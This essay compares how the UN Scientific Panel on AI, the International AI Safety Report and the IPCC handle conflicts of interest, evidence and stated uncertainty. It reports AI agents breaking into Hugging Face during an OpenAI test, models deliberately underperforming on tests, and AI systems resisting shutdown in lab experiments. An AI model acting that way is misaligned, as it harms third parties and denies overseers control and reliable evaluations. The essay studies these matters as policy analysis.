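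The Council on Foreign Relations article counts four Panel members with primary posts at large American technology firms. They appear to be Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce, who is also a professor at Stanford. The count leaves out members with ties to companies elsewhere, such as Román Orús, who co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing, and Andrei Neznamov, the Russian member, a managing director at Sberbank.

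The best reason to include people from AI developers is their inside knowledge. They can recognise an exaggerated claim, or explain why a test that looks alarming to an outsider is routine. A panel of academics might make mistakes that an engineer at a developer would catch.

This benefit is probably smaller than it sounds. Employees can seldom share unpublished results, so the Panel gains their judgement but not their companies' data. These four experts also cover frontier AI unevenly. Tadesse leads work on applying AI to social problems, Barral's work includes healthcare, and only Nickel's biography mentions research on frontier AI. Nobody on the Panel works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

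One argument against including company employees is that the Panel's conclusions on market concentration, safety testing and misuse could cost their employers money. Oweke adds that some of these firms have been accused of suppressing their own staff's unfavourable research. An employee who signs a critical finding may therefore be taking a risk that a university professor is not.

In the Safety Report, by contrast, no writer lists an AI developer as an employer, although one works for Apollo Research, which has tested models for developers before release. Eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, supplied reviewers. They could point out errors, but the writers decided what to change. This gives an assessment much of the benefit of company knowledge without letting company staff help decide the conclusions. It seems the better choice for a body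 whose independence people already doubt. The UN Panel could do something similar, because the General Assembly allows it to consult outside experts informally.

### Declarations, recusal and other safeguards

Members of the UN Panel serve in a personal capacity. As UN "experts on mission", they have promised not to accept instructions from any government or other source. They must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests when they apply and throughout their term.

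Negotiators strengthened the duty to disclose conflicts of interest as they revised the resolution. The UN's draft of June 2025 only encouraged candidates to disclose all "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The final text requires disclosure, but it drops those three adjectives and refers to interests that "may affect impartiality or independence". This wording gives candidates more room to decide that an interest does not count.

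Disclosing interests to the UN does not make them public. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, pointed out in July that the Preliminary Report contained no declarations of individual members' interests. They compare this with the practice of other bodies. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' forms in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps the forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

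People may declare more on a confidential form because journalists will not read it. But confidentiality only works if somebody other than the experts examines the forms and can act on them. Tucker and colleagues ask for a standing committee and rules on recusal, under which a member with an interest in a question steps aside while the others settle it. Recusal should be easy on a panel of 40. Nickel, for example, could sit out a finding about Meta's models and still work on everything else.

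It is also easier to write into a contract that experts serve in a personal capacity than to convey this to the public. In September 2026, Barral told journalists at a Panel event that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Both co-chairs made similar points there, and neither works for a technology company. But a listener who learned that Barral was a Google DeepMind executive might reasonably wonder whether her view was scientific or commercial.

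Interests other than employment can also affect an expert's judgement. Neznamov chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission, and Yutaka Matsuo chairs a committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, and such organisations may find it easier to raise money when people take the risks seriously. Tucker and colleagues do not question any member's integrity, but they say that the emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk resembles the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members. Because every expert has views, the practical answer is to put people with different interests on the same chapter and explain how they chose the topics.

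### Who pays for the UN Panel

The General Assembly gave the Panel no budget of its own. It asked the Secretary-General to find staff "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute, provided their contributions are made public. In the Preliminary Report, the Panel's secretariat thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy funded by eBay's founder, for money and help in kind.

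The secretariat does not state how much each donor gave, in what form, or whether conditions applied. Tucker and colleagues say that this "is not evidence of capture", and recommend that donors pay into a common pool so that no government funds a particular piece of work. They also declare their own interests. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, and the Omidyar Network has funded the website that published their article.

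The criticism became sharper in September. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it had assessed, and named OpenAI and Anthropic. Four days earlier, the Panel had published a brief about a security failure at OpenAI. The brief was critical of the company and found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. But financial ties can affect which subjects experts choose as well as how harshly they judge a company, and readers cannot tell how much these ties matter without published declarations.

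The Panel also has to stay independent of the UN itself. Oweke says that governments did not want to entrust the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, because UN agencies compete for mandates and money. Yet the head of that office coordinates the secretariat, and his staff handle its fundraising and communications. Three people from the UN University helped write and edit the Preliminary Report, but they answered to the Panel on content, which is one sensible protection.

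### What companies know and others do not

The United Nations panel describes an imbalance between AI companies and everyone else. Developers can see how their systems behave, and they design most of the methods for testing them. Some laws require disclosure, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. In the panel's view, confidence in the safety of these systems therefore depends largely on the companies' goodwill, whereas medicines and aircraft undergo independent testing.

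The Panel cannot change this. The General Assembly did not entitle it to demand documents or inspect models, so it can only request access. When the Panel published its September brief, Guterres encouraged experts "from frontier AI labs and AI safety institutes" to engage with it, as dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported.

The subject of that brief shows how much depends on such cooperation. During a test at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), in which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced the brief, presents the incident as a case where a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment came together outside a laboratory. About 1,200 agents exchanged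 more than 70,000 messages and files. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had given the same figures in August in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. No outsider could have counted those messages without access to OpenAI's records.

This was a favourable case for the Panel because the agents had attacked another company. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the Panel might never have heard about it.

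### The weaknesses of each kind of evidence

Peer-reviewed papers have passed the strictest checks, but they are slow to appear. The Preliminary Report cites two versions of METR's study of how long a software task AI systems can complete: a web post from March 2025 and a conference paper from 2026. The study's main result is that this length doubles every four to seven months, so it had probably doubled at least once by the time the reviewed version appeared.

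Preprints and working papers come out sooner than journal articles but may not have been independently reviewed. The Panel's contrast between employment in the United States and in Denmark, a prominent finding in a UN report, rests on two working papers. Journals had not yet vetted the versions cited. The Panel could hardly have left these studies out, since they are among the best available on the question, but its members had to review them themselves in a few months.

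Companies publish system cards, which describe a model and its pre-release tests, and frameworks that set out when they would hold a model back. These contain details that outsiders would not otherwise have, but the company decides which tests to run and which results to publish. The Panel states that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their own risk thresholds, and it cites four documents in support, all by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. These documents are good evidence of what the companies have promised, but much weaker evidence that they have kept those promises.

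Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, have no product to sell. Their main difficulty is access. One promising technique reads a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, but an institute can use it on a closed model only if the developer gives it access to the model's internals. The institutes also face problems common to all AI testing. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training, or may recognise that it is being tested and deliberately perform worse. Keeping the questions secret helps prevent memorisation, but it also prevents other researchers from checking the quality of the questions.

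Incident databases record harm in actual use, which no laboratory test can do. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology each run one. But these databases contain only what somebody noticed and reported. If the number of entries doubles in a year, AI may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or more journalists may be writing about it. Misuse of openly released models is especially easy to miss, because people can run them on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor them. Under European Union law, providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents, which should make the European figures more complete than the rest.

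### Tracing one finding to its source

Scientific assessments can depend heavily on companies for evidence. The 2026 Safety Report's finding on cyberattacks, for example, rests largely on AI companies' own security analyses. Five months later, the United Nations panel also reported that criminals use AI in cyberattacks. In a passage on how people might use openly released models to produce malware, the panel cites two sources, the Safety Report and a 2025 post by Anthropic about an espionage campaign the company had disrupted.

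The Safety Report relies on company analyses for its finding, and a company wrote the other source, so a reader who looks up these references might wrongly conclude that two independent sources agree. The Anthropic post is also an odd choice for a passage about open models, because the attackers used Anthropic's closed model, which the company could monitor and cut off.

The finding is probably true. A company has little reason to make up criminal customers, and several companies have reported them. Outsiders have much less basis for judging how common such attacks are or how much the AI contributed. A company may play down misuse to protect its reputation, or describe it dramatically because a model that spies want to use sounds powerful. Victims can seldom resolve this uncertainty, because they see the attack but often cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote the code.

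Tucker and colleagues complain more generally that the Panel criticises developers for assessing themselves but then relies on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence" for its claims about capabilities. This is partly fair, since the Panel took its scores for Humanity's Last Exam from Scale AI, which sells data to AI developers. But its figures on task length come from METR and those on mathematics from the research organisation Epoch AI, neither of which builds AI models. A simple remedy would be for both assessments to mark every finding that rests only on developers' own statements, so that ministers could see which claims nobody else has checked.

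### Languages and countries missing from the evidence

The Panel's members acknowledge that research on the effects of AI comes mostly from English-language settings in high-income countries. Economic studies focus disproportionately on advanced economies, large firms and formal work. This limits what other governments can learn from the comparison between the United States and Denmark. If institutions can make AI affect jobs differently in two rich countries, governments cannot safely assume that either result applies to a country where most people work informally.

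The same gap affects evidence on safety. AI models give unsafe answers more often in languages with little digital text than in English, so a model that passes a safety test in English may still be dangerous in another language. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned a sentence about intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides. Safeguards may also fail to cover local crimes. The Panel gives the example of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language.

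Evidence from poorer countries can change an assessment's conclusions as well as fill gaps in its evidence. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease. The screening prevented blindness because a care network already existed to treat the patients it identified. A study of the software's accuracy alone would not have shown that the benefit depended on this network.

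A regionally balanced panel should be better at finding such work, and there are signs that this one is. The Panel cites three papers for its statement that current AI systems reflect only a small part of the world's languages and cultures. Two Panel members, Tuka Alhanai and Anna Korhonen, each helped to write a different one of these papers. In a field with so few specialists, the people best able to judge the research are often those who did it. That is a good reason to have them on the Panel, but others should decide how much weight their papers deserve.

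The Panel may only assess existing research, so better selection cannot make up for studies that nobody has done. The most the Panel can do about a missing study is ask for one clearly. Its members describe the bias towards rich, English-speaking countries among their main findings, but leave it out of the list of evidence gaps at the end, where a research funder would be most likely to look.

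## Weighing the evidence and stating uncertainty

Assessment authors must decide how far to trust each conclusion, then tell readers who will not check the evidence themselves. An official who reads that a harm is "likely" needs to know whether that means six chances in ten or nine, and whether the conclusion is based on thirty studies or two. IPCC authors follow a written method for this. The two AI assessments mostly use ordinary words.

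### The IPCC's scales for confidence and likelihood

The IPCC's present method for stating uncertainty dates from July 2010, when scientists from its three working groups met in California to agree on a common approach. Until then the groups had used different systems. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), Working Group I mostly gave likelihoods, while Working Group II combined likelihood with confidence. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* recounts that the climate scientist Stephen Schneider had done much to start the search for a common language.

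The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) asks authors to begin by rating the degree of agreement as low, medium or high and the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research give consistent results, so ten papers that reuse one dataset should count for less than three that measure the same thing in different ways.

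The authors use the two ratings to choose a level of confidence on a five-step scale from very low to very high. There is no formula, so two teams could assign different levels to the same pair of ratings, but stronger evidence and wider agreement should raise confidence. When the evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report those ratings and assign no level. They should present "low confidence" findings only on matters of major concern, and explain why they are including them.

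In 2007, Working Group II defined "high confidence" as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, according to the IPCC's *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment*. The 2010 method does not assign probabilities to confidence levels. Confidence now describes how good the basis for a finding is, and a separate scale describes the chance of an outcome.

| Likelihood term | Probability of the outcome |
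|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". A reader who sees only "likely" can reasonably infer that the authors were not ready to defend a probability of 90% or more.

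If authors barely understand a process or cannot measure it, they give only the ratings for evidence and agreement. If they know the direction of a change but not its size, they may assign confidence. They may use a likelihood term only if they can defend a probability with statistics, models or a formal survey of experts, and their confidence is high or very high. When authors know enough to give percentages, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer those to the likelihood terms. They also warn against writing "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know".

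Authors may also state a finding as plain fact when the evidence is overwhelming, as they did in 2021 when they called human influence on warming "unequivocal". The chapter must give a traceable account of each key finding, explaining what evidence the authors used and how they reached their rating.

Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes criticism that authors applied the method inconsistently in the IPCC's fifth assessment and that the differences between the scales remain unclear. According to *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, confidence statements often rest on expert judgement instead of a process that others could repeat. "Medium confidence" may reflect different standards in different chapters. Still, a critic can open a chapter and dispute its rating, which is impossible when authors write only that something "may" happen.

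### How readers interpret the words

*Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a scholarly book about the IPCC, describes the panel's calibrated language as highly specialised. Most readers don't learn it. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por showed 223 people in the United States sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability each sentence conveyed. Some participants saw only the sentences, some could also consult the IPCC's table for converting its terms into probabilities, and others saw the numerical range printed beside each term.

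Study participants interpreted the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC defines them. They took "very likely" to mean well under 90% and "very unlikely" to mean well over 10%. Their answers also varied with their politics and their views on climate change. Including each term's numerical range in the sentence brought the answers closer to the IPCC's definitions and helped people tell the terms apart, whatever their views.

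Budescu and colleagues repeated the work in 24 countries and 17 languages, with more than 10,000 people, and published the results in 2014. In every sample, readers again placed the terms too close to 50%, and the printed numbers again reduced the error but did not remove it.

These participants were members of the public reading single sentences, and a civil servant who works with IPCC reports every week may do better. But the remedy adds a few characters to each sentence, and a conversion table at the front of a report is clearly a poor substitute.

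The wording of a risk also affects how readers judge it. A 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest giving both. They also cite evidence that readers interpret a likelihood term differently depending on how serious the consequences seem. This is a particular problem for AI assessments, where words such as "could" and "plausible" describe events that range from a faulty answer to a pandemic.

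### Comparing climate models and scenarios

IPCC authors can often give probabilities because many research groups model the same climate. The groups build their own computer models and, in a project called CMIP, run an agreed set of experiments with the same inputs. IPCC authors compare the results with each other and with past observations. If differently built models produce similar results, the authors have more reason to trust those results.

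The spread between models still understates the uncertainty, because groups borrow one another's code and may all leave out the same process. Comparing models with observations therefore provides a separate check. Before the IPCC's 2021 report, several new models projected more warming than the historical record supported. The report combined the models with observations and evidence from past climates, and concluded that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would likely warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C.

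Future emissions depend on political choices, so physical models cannot predict them. Researchers instead write scenarios, each with its own path for emissions, and estimate how the climate would respond to each. The IPCC does not normally attach probabilities to these scenarios.

Scenarios also go out of date. PINA, a Pacific news service, reported that IPCC chair Jim Skea said the highest emissions in the new CMIP experiments will be lower than before, partly because of progress in clean energy. Many of the lowest-emission paths no longer fit recent trends, because governments have made too little progress in cutting emissions. Skea added that IPCC authors would assess several databases of scenarios without endorsing one, and that a narrower range of emissions may not produce a narrower range of temperatures.

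### What AI assessments have instead

AI has no equivalent of a climate model. The two AI assessments rely on capability trends, laboratory tests, expert surveys and, more recently, the first quantitative risk models.

Trends are the easiest kind of evidence to measure but the riskiest to extend. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could complete software tasks that take a person about 30 minutes, with 80% success, and that this length had been doubling about every seven months. The United Nations panel gives a range of four to seven months. Two more years of growth would bring agents to tasks of about five hours if the length doubled every seven months, and 32 hours if it doubled every four. The test tasks also leave out two difficulties of real work, missing information and the need to coordinate with others. Trends can stop, too, as when the speed of passenger aircraft climbed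 quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off.

Laboratory tests show what a system can do under set conditions. In one set of AI research tasks, agents beat human researchers at the two-hour tasks but succeeded less often at the eight-hour ones. To estimate how much such agents speed up AI development, somebody still has to judge how often researchers face tasks of each length and how much time they spend on vague goals and slow experiments.

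In surveys, experts state their judgements directly. Forecasters in a pilot study estimated the chance that AI would soon compress six years of its own progress into two. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of prediction) gave 8%. In another survey, which the United Nations panel cites, economists and others forecast productivity growth. Most of the disagreement remained even among people who assumed the same pace of AI progress, because they differed on how labour markets would absorb it.

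Experts' forecasts in surveys can quickly prove wrong. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave even odds that AI would reach 75% by 2030 on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test. According to the United Nations panel, the best score had already reached 88% in 2026. The two figures may cover slightly different problems, but the experts clearly expected slower progress. That doesn't mean they also underestimate the harm AI will do, a different question with far less data.

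### The first models of AI risk

A risk model links an AI system's capabilities to actual harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to describe the progress made on such models. The models cover cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and parts of the loss-of-control problem.

One approach models a single scenario, such as a cyberattack. The modellers estimate how often attackers try, how likely they are to succeed at each step, and how much damage a successful attack does. They start with figures from past attacks, then ask experts how an AI system with a given test score would change each figure. They run the calculation many times with values drawn from the experts' ranges. This produces a range for the damage expected in a year, and can also show which step holds attackers back.

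The other main approach uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. The network can include defenders' actions. Its designers want to estimate the probability that a threat crosses a set threshold, at which a government might require an audit or a pause.

Both kinds of model handle correlated causes poorly. Suppose an attack has three steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 12.5% of the time. But an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. If the same ability decided all three steps, the attack would succeed 50% of the time. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. Estimating the correlations is laborious, since ten quantities form 45 pairs and each pair may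 need its own guess.

The inputs are also weak. Benchmarks indicate whether a capability exists but provide little evidence of how often people will use it for harm. Incident records seldom show whether AI contributed. Few experts understand both AI and a field such as virology, so some teams have tried using language models as simulated experts. This saves money, but the resulting estimates of the danger of AI systems come from AI systems themselves.

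Nobody can check the results of AI risk models, and this is the largest difference from climate science. An insurer can compare a flood risk model with flood records, but the catastrophes in AI risk models have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend building several models with different assumptions and comparing them, as climate scientists do. Two models might give different estimates of the annual damage yet rank the same three safeguards in the same order, and a government could act on that ranking.

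This advice is sound, but for some time agreement between AI risk models will be weaker evidence than agreement between climate models. Climate models share well-tested physics and a record of past measurements. Two AI risk models may agree only because their builders consulted the same few experts and used the same benchmarks. Jackson and colleagues also note that modellers cover only some of the possible scenarios, which makes many of their totals lower bounds. A government can use such a model to help choose between safeguards, but not to show that a system is safe.

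### What a single number hides

When experts disagree, the choice of summary statistic can decide the policy. Suppose ten experts estimate the chance of a serious AI incident within ten years. Five say 1%, three say 5% and two say 40%. The median is 3%, the mean is 10%, and the range is 1% to 40%.

Suppose the incident would cost a country $100 billion and a $5 billion programme would prevent it. A finance minister who sees only the median expects a loss of $3 billion and rejects the programme. The mean gives an expected loss of $10 billion, which would easily justify the programme. The range gives an expected loss of between $1 billion and $40 billion, which is too wide to decide the matter, but a sensible minister who saw it would ask why two experts differ so much from the rest.

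The reasons behind the two high estimates matter more than the choice between mean and median. The two experts may have seen test results that the others have not, in which case the government should get those results before deciding. They may also define "serious incident" more broadly, or they may be wrong. Their estimates strongly affect the mean, which would fall from 10% to 2.5% without them. The median limits the effect of a single extreme estimate, but it would stay at 3% even if both experts raised their estimates to 90%.

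Calibrated language does not solve this problem. The panel's median and mean estimates both fall within "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, but two of the ten members' estimates fall within "about as likely as not". If the panel must agree on one phrase, "very unlikely" would be accurate for eight members but would hide the only disagreement that could change the decision.

Discussion can remove the disagreement even earlier. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that authors write down their own estimates before they talk. An assessment team could then publish all ten estimates with the main reasons for them. The list would take only a few lines, and a government could calculate the mean or median itself.

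### Whether consensus understates extreme outcomes

Climate researchers have debated for decades whether seeking consensus makes assessments too mild. Anthony Patt argued in *Extreme Outcomes* (1999) that experts disagree most about rare and severe events, so a large group that needs consensus is tempted to say little about them. Readers may then think the group judged such events unimportant, when its members could not agree on what to say.

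In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues discussed the IPCC's projection, published that year, that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets, because models could not yet represent it well. The IPCC said so in the text, but a planner who designed a sea wall using only the headline range would have ignored one of the main dangers. Oppenheimer and colleagues wanted assessments to give as much attention to disagreement among experts as to agreement.

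Keynyn Brysse and colleagues offered a broader explanation in *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013). They compared earlier projections with later observations and found that scientists had underestimated several important changes and overestimated less often. They attributed this to scientific norms of restraint and distrust of strong claims, which lead researchers to demand more evidence for an alarming result than for a reassuring one.

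Defenders of restraint answer that it protects credibility. Opponents can quote one exaggerated claim for years, and a government that has accepted a cautious finding cannot easily dismiss it as alarmist. This is partly true, but understating a risk can also do harm, for example by leaving people behind a sea wall that is too low. The IPCC has since found a better compromise. In 2021 it kept a likely range for sea level rise but added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100 under very high emissions. It could therefore warn planners of the danger without first agreeing on a probability.

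Critics often make the opposite charge, that AI assessments give speculative risks too much weight. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that forecasters have neither past cases nor a tested theory from which to estimate the chance of human extinction, so a figure such as 5% looks scientific but isn't. Narayanan later served as a senior adviser to the 2026 Safety Report and Kapoor as one of its writers, so the report's contributors include people who seriously doubt such estimates. Tucker and colleagues make a related criticism of the UN Panel's emphasis on catastrophic risk.

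The two charges concern different mistakes, raising false alarms and missing real dangers, and trying hard to avoid one makes the other more likely. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors to keep this trade-off in mind when they form a finding. In climate science, critics who say scientists understate the risks can point to measurements that turned out worse than projected. Nobody has such a record for catastrophic AI risks, so neither side can yet show that AI experts lean one way.

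The same report can both exaggerate and understate a risk. Experts may give loss of control a long chapter, which makes it seem probable, and then agree on a bland sentence that hides how worried some of them are. They can address the first problem by explaining that they chose the subject because of its possible severity, and the second by publishing the range of their views. They can do both without giving a probability they cannot defend.

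### How the two AI assessments express doubt

Bengio and colleagues often use the phrase "experts disagree". In their section on AI capabilities up to 2030, they report disagreement on at least six questions, such as whether AI's skill at mathematical reasoning will carry over to other fields. They sometimes give the arguments on each side and end the section with a list of evidence gaps. But they put numbers on the disagreement only for the automation of AI research, so on the other questions readers cannot tell whether the experts split evenly or one person dissented.

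Bengio and colleagues also present four scenarios for 2030, which the OECD developed. They call all four plausible but give no probabilities. The scenarios range from progress stalling to AI systems matching or surpassing people at cognitive tasks. This resembles the IPCC's treatment of emissions scenarios, except that governments can choose their emissions but have much less influence over whether a method of training AI reaches its limits. Experts could have offered at least a rough forecast on that question.

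The United Nations panel describes its report as a "broad consensus" whose every point members need not endorse. Its mandate is to document disagreement as well as agreement, yet it does not indicate which findings members disputed. The panel lists seven areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including effects on jobs and the use of AI to make biological weapons. This list is useful, but the panel does not rate its confidence in the other main findings, so a reader might assume that they are all equally secure.

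The two groups also qualify the same evidence in opposite directions. Both cite the comparison of AI agents with human researchers on two-hour and eight-hour tasks. Bengio and colleagues call it suggestive and explain why real research is harder than the test. The Panel's members note that AI systems have improved since the test and call the result "a floor, not a ceiling". Both points are reasonable, and a traceable account would have included both.

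Such an account might also have exposed a discrepancy in the Panel's treatment of the productivity survey. The main text gives about 1.2% a year as the median forecast for AI's contribution to American productivity growth by 2030, but the footnote gives 1.2% as the forecast for productivity growth as a whole. A finance ministry would plan very differently depending on which version is right.

Neither method lets a minister compare the strength of two findings at a glance. Of the two AI assessments, the Safety Report shows more clearly what experts dispute. The Panel's economists come closest to good practice, because they set out competing forecasts that differ by an order of magnitude and explain what drives them.

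### One finding in IPCC form

The Panel states in its section on AI agents that "the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents grows significantly" as systems gain more agency. It adds that current oversight cannot adequately manage this risk, because systems may hide their abilities or intentions. An IPCC author would have to rate each of these claims separately.

Researchers directly observed AI systems resisting shutdown in laboratory experiments, so the authors could state as fact that this happened in those experiments.

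Several studies have found that models recognise tests or underperform on them, and few researchers seem to dispute this. But the studies do not show how often a dangerous model has passed a test, so a fair rating for the claim about oversight would be medium evidence, high agreement and medium confidence.

The claim that the risk grows with autonomy depends mostly on reasoning. A system that can do more without supervision has more opportunities to escape control, but when the Panel published its report nobody had measured how the chance changes. Experts also differ on how soon such systems will be capable enough. The authors could defend the direction of the change with low confidence. They could not defend "significantly", which implies a size, or any likelihood term. A revised version might read:

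In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Current tests cannot reliably reveal whether a model is hiding dangerous abilities (medium evidence, high agreement; medium confidence). Giving AI agents more autonomy increases the chance that people will lose control of them (limited evidence, medium agreement; low confidence). The evidence does not support an estimate of the size of this increase or the probability of losing control.

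The Panel's members might choose different ratings, but a specialist who disagrees with these would at least know which one to challenge. A minister would learn that the case for better tests is stronger than the case for any particular estimate of the danger.

The revised version also has a drawback, because many readers will take "low confidence" to mean "unlikely", when it means that the evidence is thin. It would need an added sentence explaining that the finding was included because the harm could be severe and irreversible. The finding would also need to be reviewed soon, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face later that month. The review would have to determine whether one case outside the laboratory is enough to change "limited" to "medium".

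## Reviewing the report and agreeing its summary

Ratings such as "medium confidence" are the authors' own judgements, so an assessment also needs outsiders to challenge them. Reviewers of the IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change sent 23,462 comments on the first draft and 51,387 on the second, and governments sent 3,158 on the final draft. That is 78,007 comments in total, or more than 330 for each of the 234 authors. The three volumes of the previous assessment together drew just over 140,000, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC*.

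### Two rounds of review

Experts comment on the first draft, which governments receive only for information, and both groups comment on the second. The drafts stay confidential until governments accept the report, and the IPCC then publishes them with the comments and replies.

A chapter's review editors normally include a member of the bureau and an independent expert. They attend the meetings where authors deal with the comments, advise them on contentious points, and report in writing to the governments. If a significant scientific disagreement remains, they must make sure an annex describes it.

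Much of the government review comes from the countries that supply the authors. Hannah Hughes, in *The Politics of Approval* (2024), studied the comments on the first draft of the physical science summary for the IPCC's 2007 assessment. Nine of the ten countries that commented most also supplied, together, 78% of the summary's authors. Smaller administrations often lack the staff to take part. In an IPCC survey, six of the 19 developing and transition countries that replied had not organised a government review of any report in two assessment cycles. A large number of comments is therefore evidence that many people checked the text, but not that they looked at it from many different positions.

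### Line-by-line approval

After the last written comments, the authors have about two weeks to redraft the summary. Delegates may see the new version only a day, or even an hour, before the approval session opens. The session usually lasts about five days. Staff project the text on a screen, and the co-chairs take delegates through it one sentence at a time, joined on the podium by the people who wrote that part. When delegates cannot agree, a smaller group goes to another room or the corridor to work out the wording. Delegates may still be on the opening paragraphs at the end of the second day, and most sessions finish with them working through the night.

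The summary must be consistent with the chapters. The authors judge whether each proposed change is, and they can refuse a sentence that the evidence does not support. But approval requires consensus, so a government can block a sentence even if the evidence supports it. Governments can therefore make a summary vaguer or shorter much more easily than they can make it false.

For example, at a session in Madrid in 1995, delegates from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected to the authors' conclusion that people were affecting the climate. After a long argument over which adjective to use, participants agreed that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible" human influence. Hughes recounts that during the session the Saudi delegation exchanged notes with Don Pearlman, who led a fossil fuel industry lobby group.

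Ben Santer, the lead author of the chapter concerned, revised it after the meeting, and critics accused him of tampering with the science. The IPCC's leaders replied that he had followed the procedure. After governments accept a chapter, authors may still make small editorial corrections. They may make other changes only to make the chapter consistent with the summary, and they must list those changes in writing. If a chapter and the summary agree, the chapter may therefore have been changed to match.

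Few governments fully use their power. On average, 111 governments have attended the sessions that approve the synthesis report. Most sent only one delegate, who could not be in the main hall and a side meeting at the same time. During the approval of the three working group reports of the latest assessment, the European Union and its members made 24% of the recorded interventions, India 15%, Saudi Arabia 11% and the United States 9%.

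Yet approval also gives developing countries a say that they lack earlier in the process. About a third of those who drafted the summaries in the last two assessments came from the United States, Germany and Britain. India sends small delegations but speaks more than Japan, which sends the largest.

### The 2014 dispute over country groups

In April 2014, delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's report on mitigation. Governments were also negotiating a new climate agreement, which they hoped to conclude in Paris the following year. Under the existing Kyoto Protocol, only developed countries had targets for cutting emissions. Governments could therefore use a chart showing whose emissions were growing fastest to argue about who should have targets next.

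The authors had sorted countries into four income groups, and much of the recent growth in emissions came from the upper-middle-income group, which included China. Governments on both sides had already criticized the draft in written comments. One objection, reflecting the position of developed countries, was that the summary omitted the role of Asian coal in driving up global emissions. Another was that it was factually wrong to say that developed countries bore much of the responsibility, because developing countries had produced 48% of all emissions between 1850 and 2010. China objected that the summary concentrated on 2000 to 2010 and neglected longer trends and emissions per person.

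All these figures can be correct at once. A country with a large population that industrialized recently looks worse in a chart of annual emissions growth than in one of historical emissions per person, so the choice of chart determines which countries seem most responsible.

Delegates could not agree, so they removed the figures that divided emissions by income group and region, and the text explaining them. The approved summary still showed how global emissions had grown, which gases and economic sectors they came from, and how population and income had driven the growth, but not which groups of countries had produced those emissions. The deleted material remained in the technical summary and the chapters.

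Delegates also deleted almost 75% of the section on international cooperation, according to Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped to lead the underlying chapter. He suggested afterwards that "Summary by Policymakers" would be a better name for the document.

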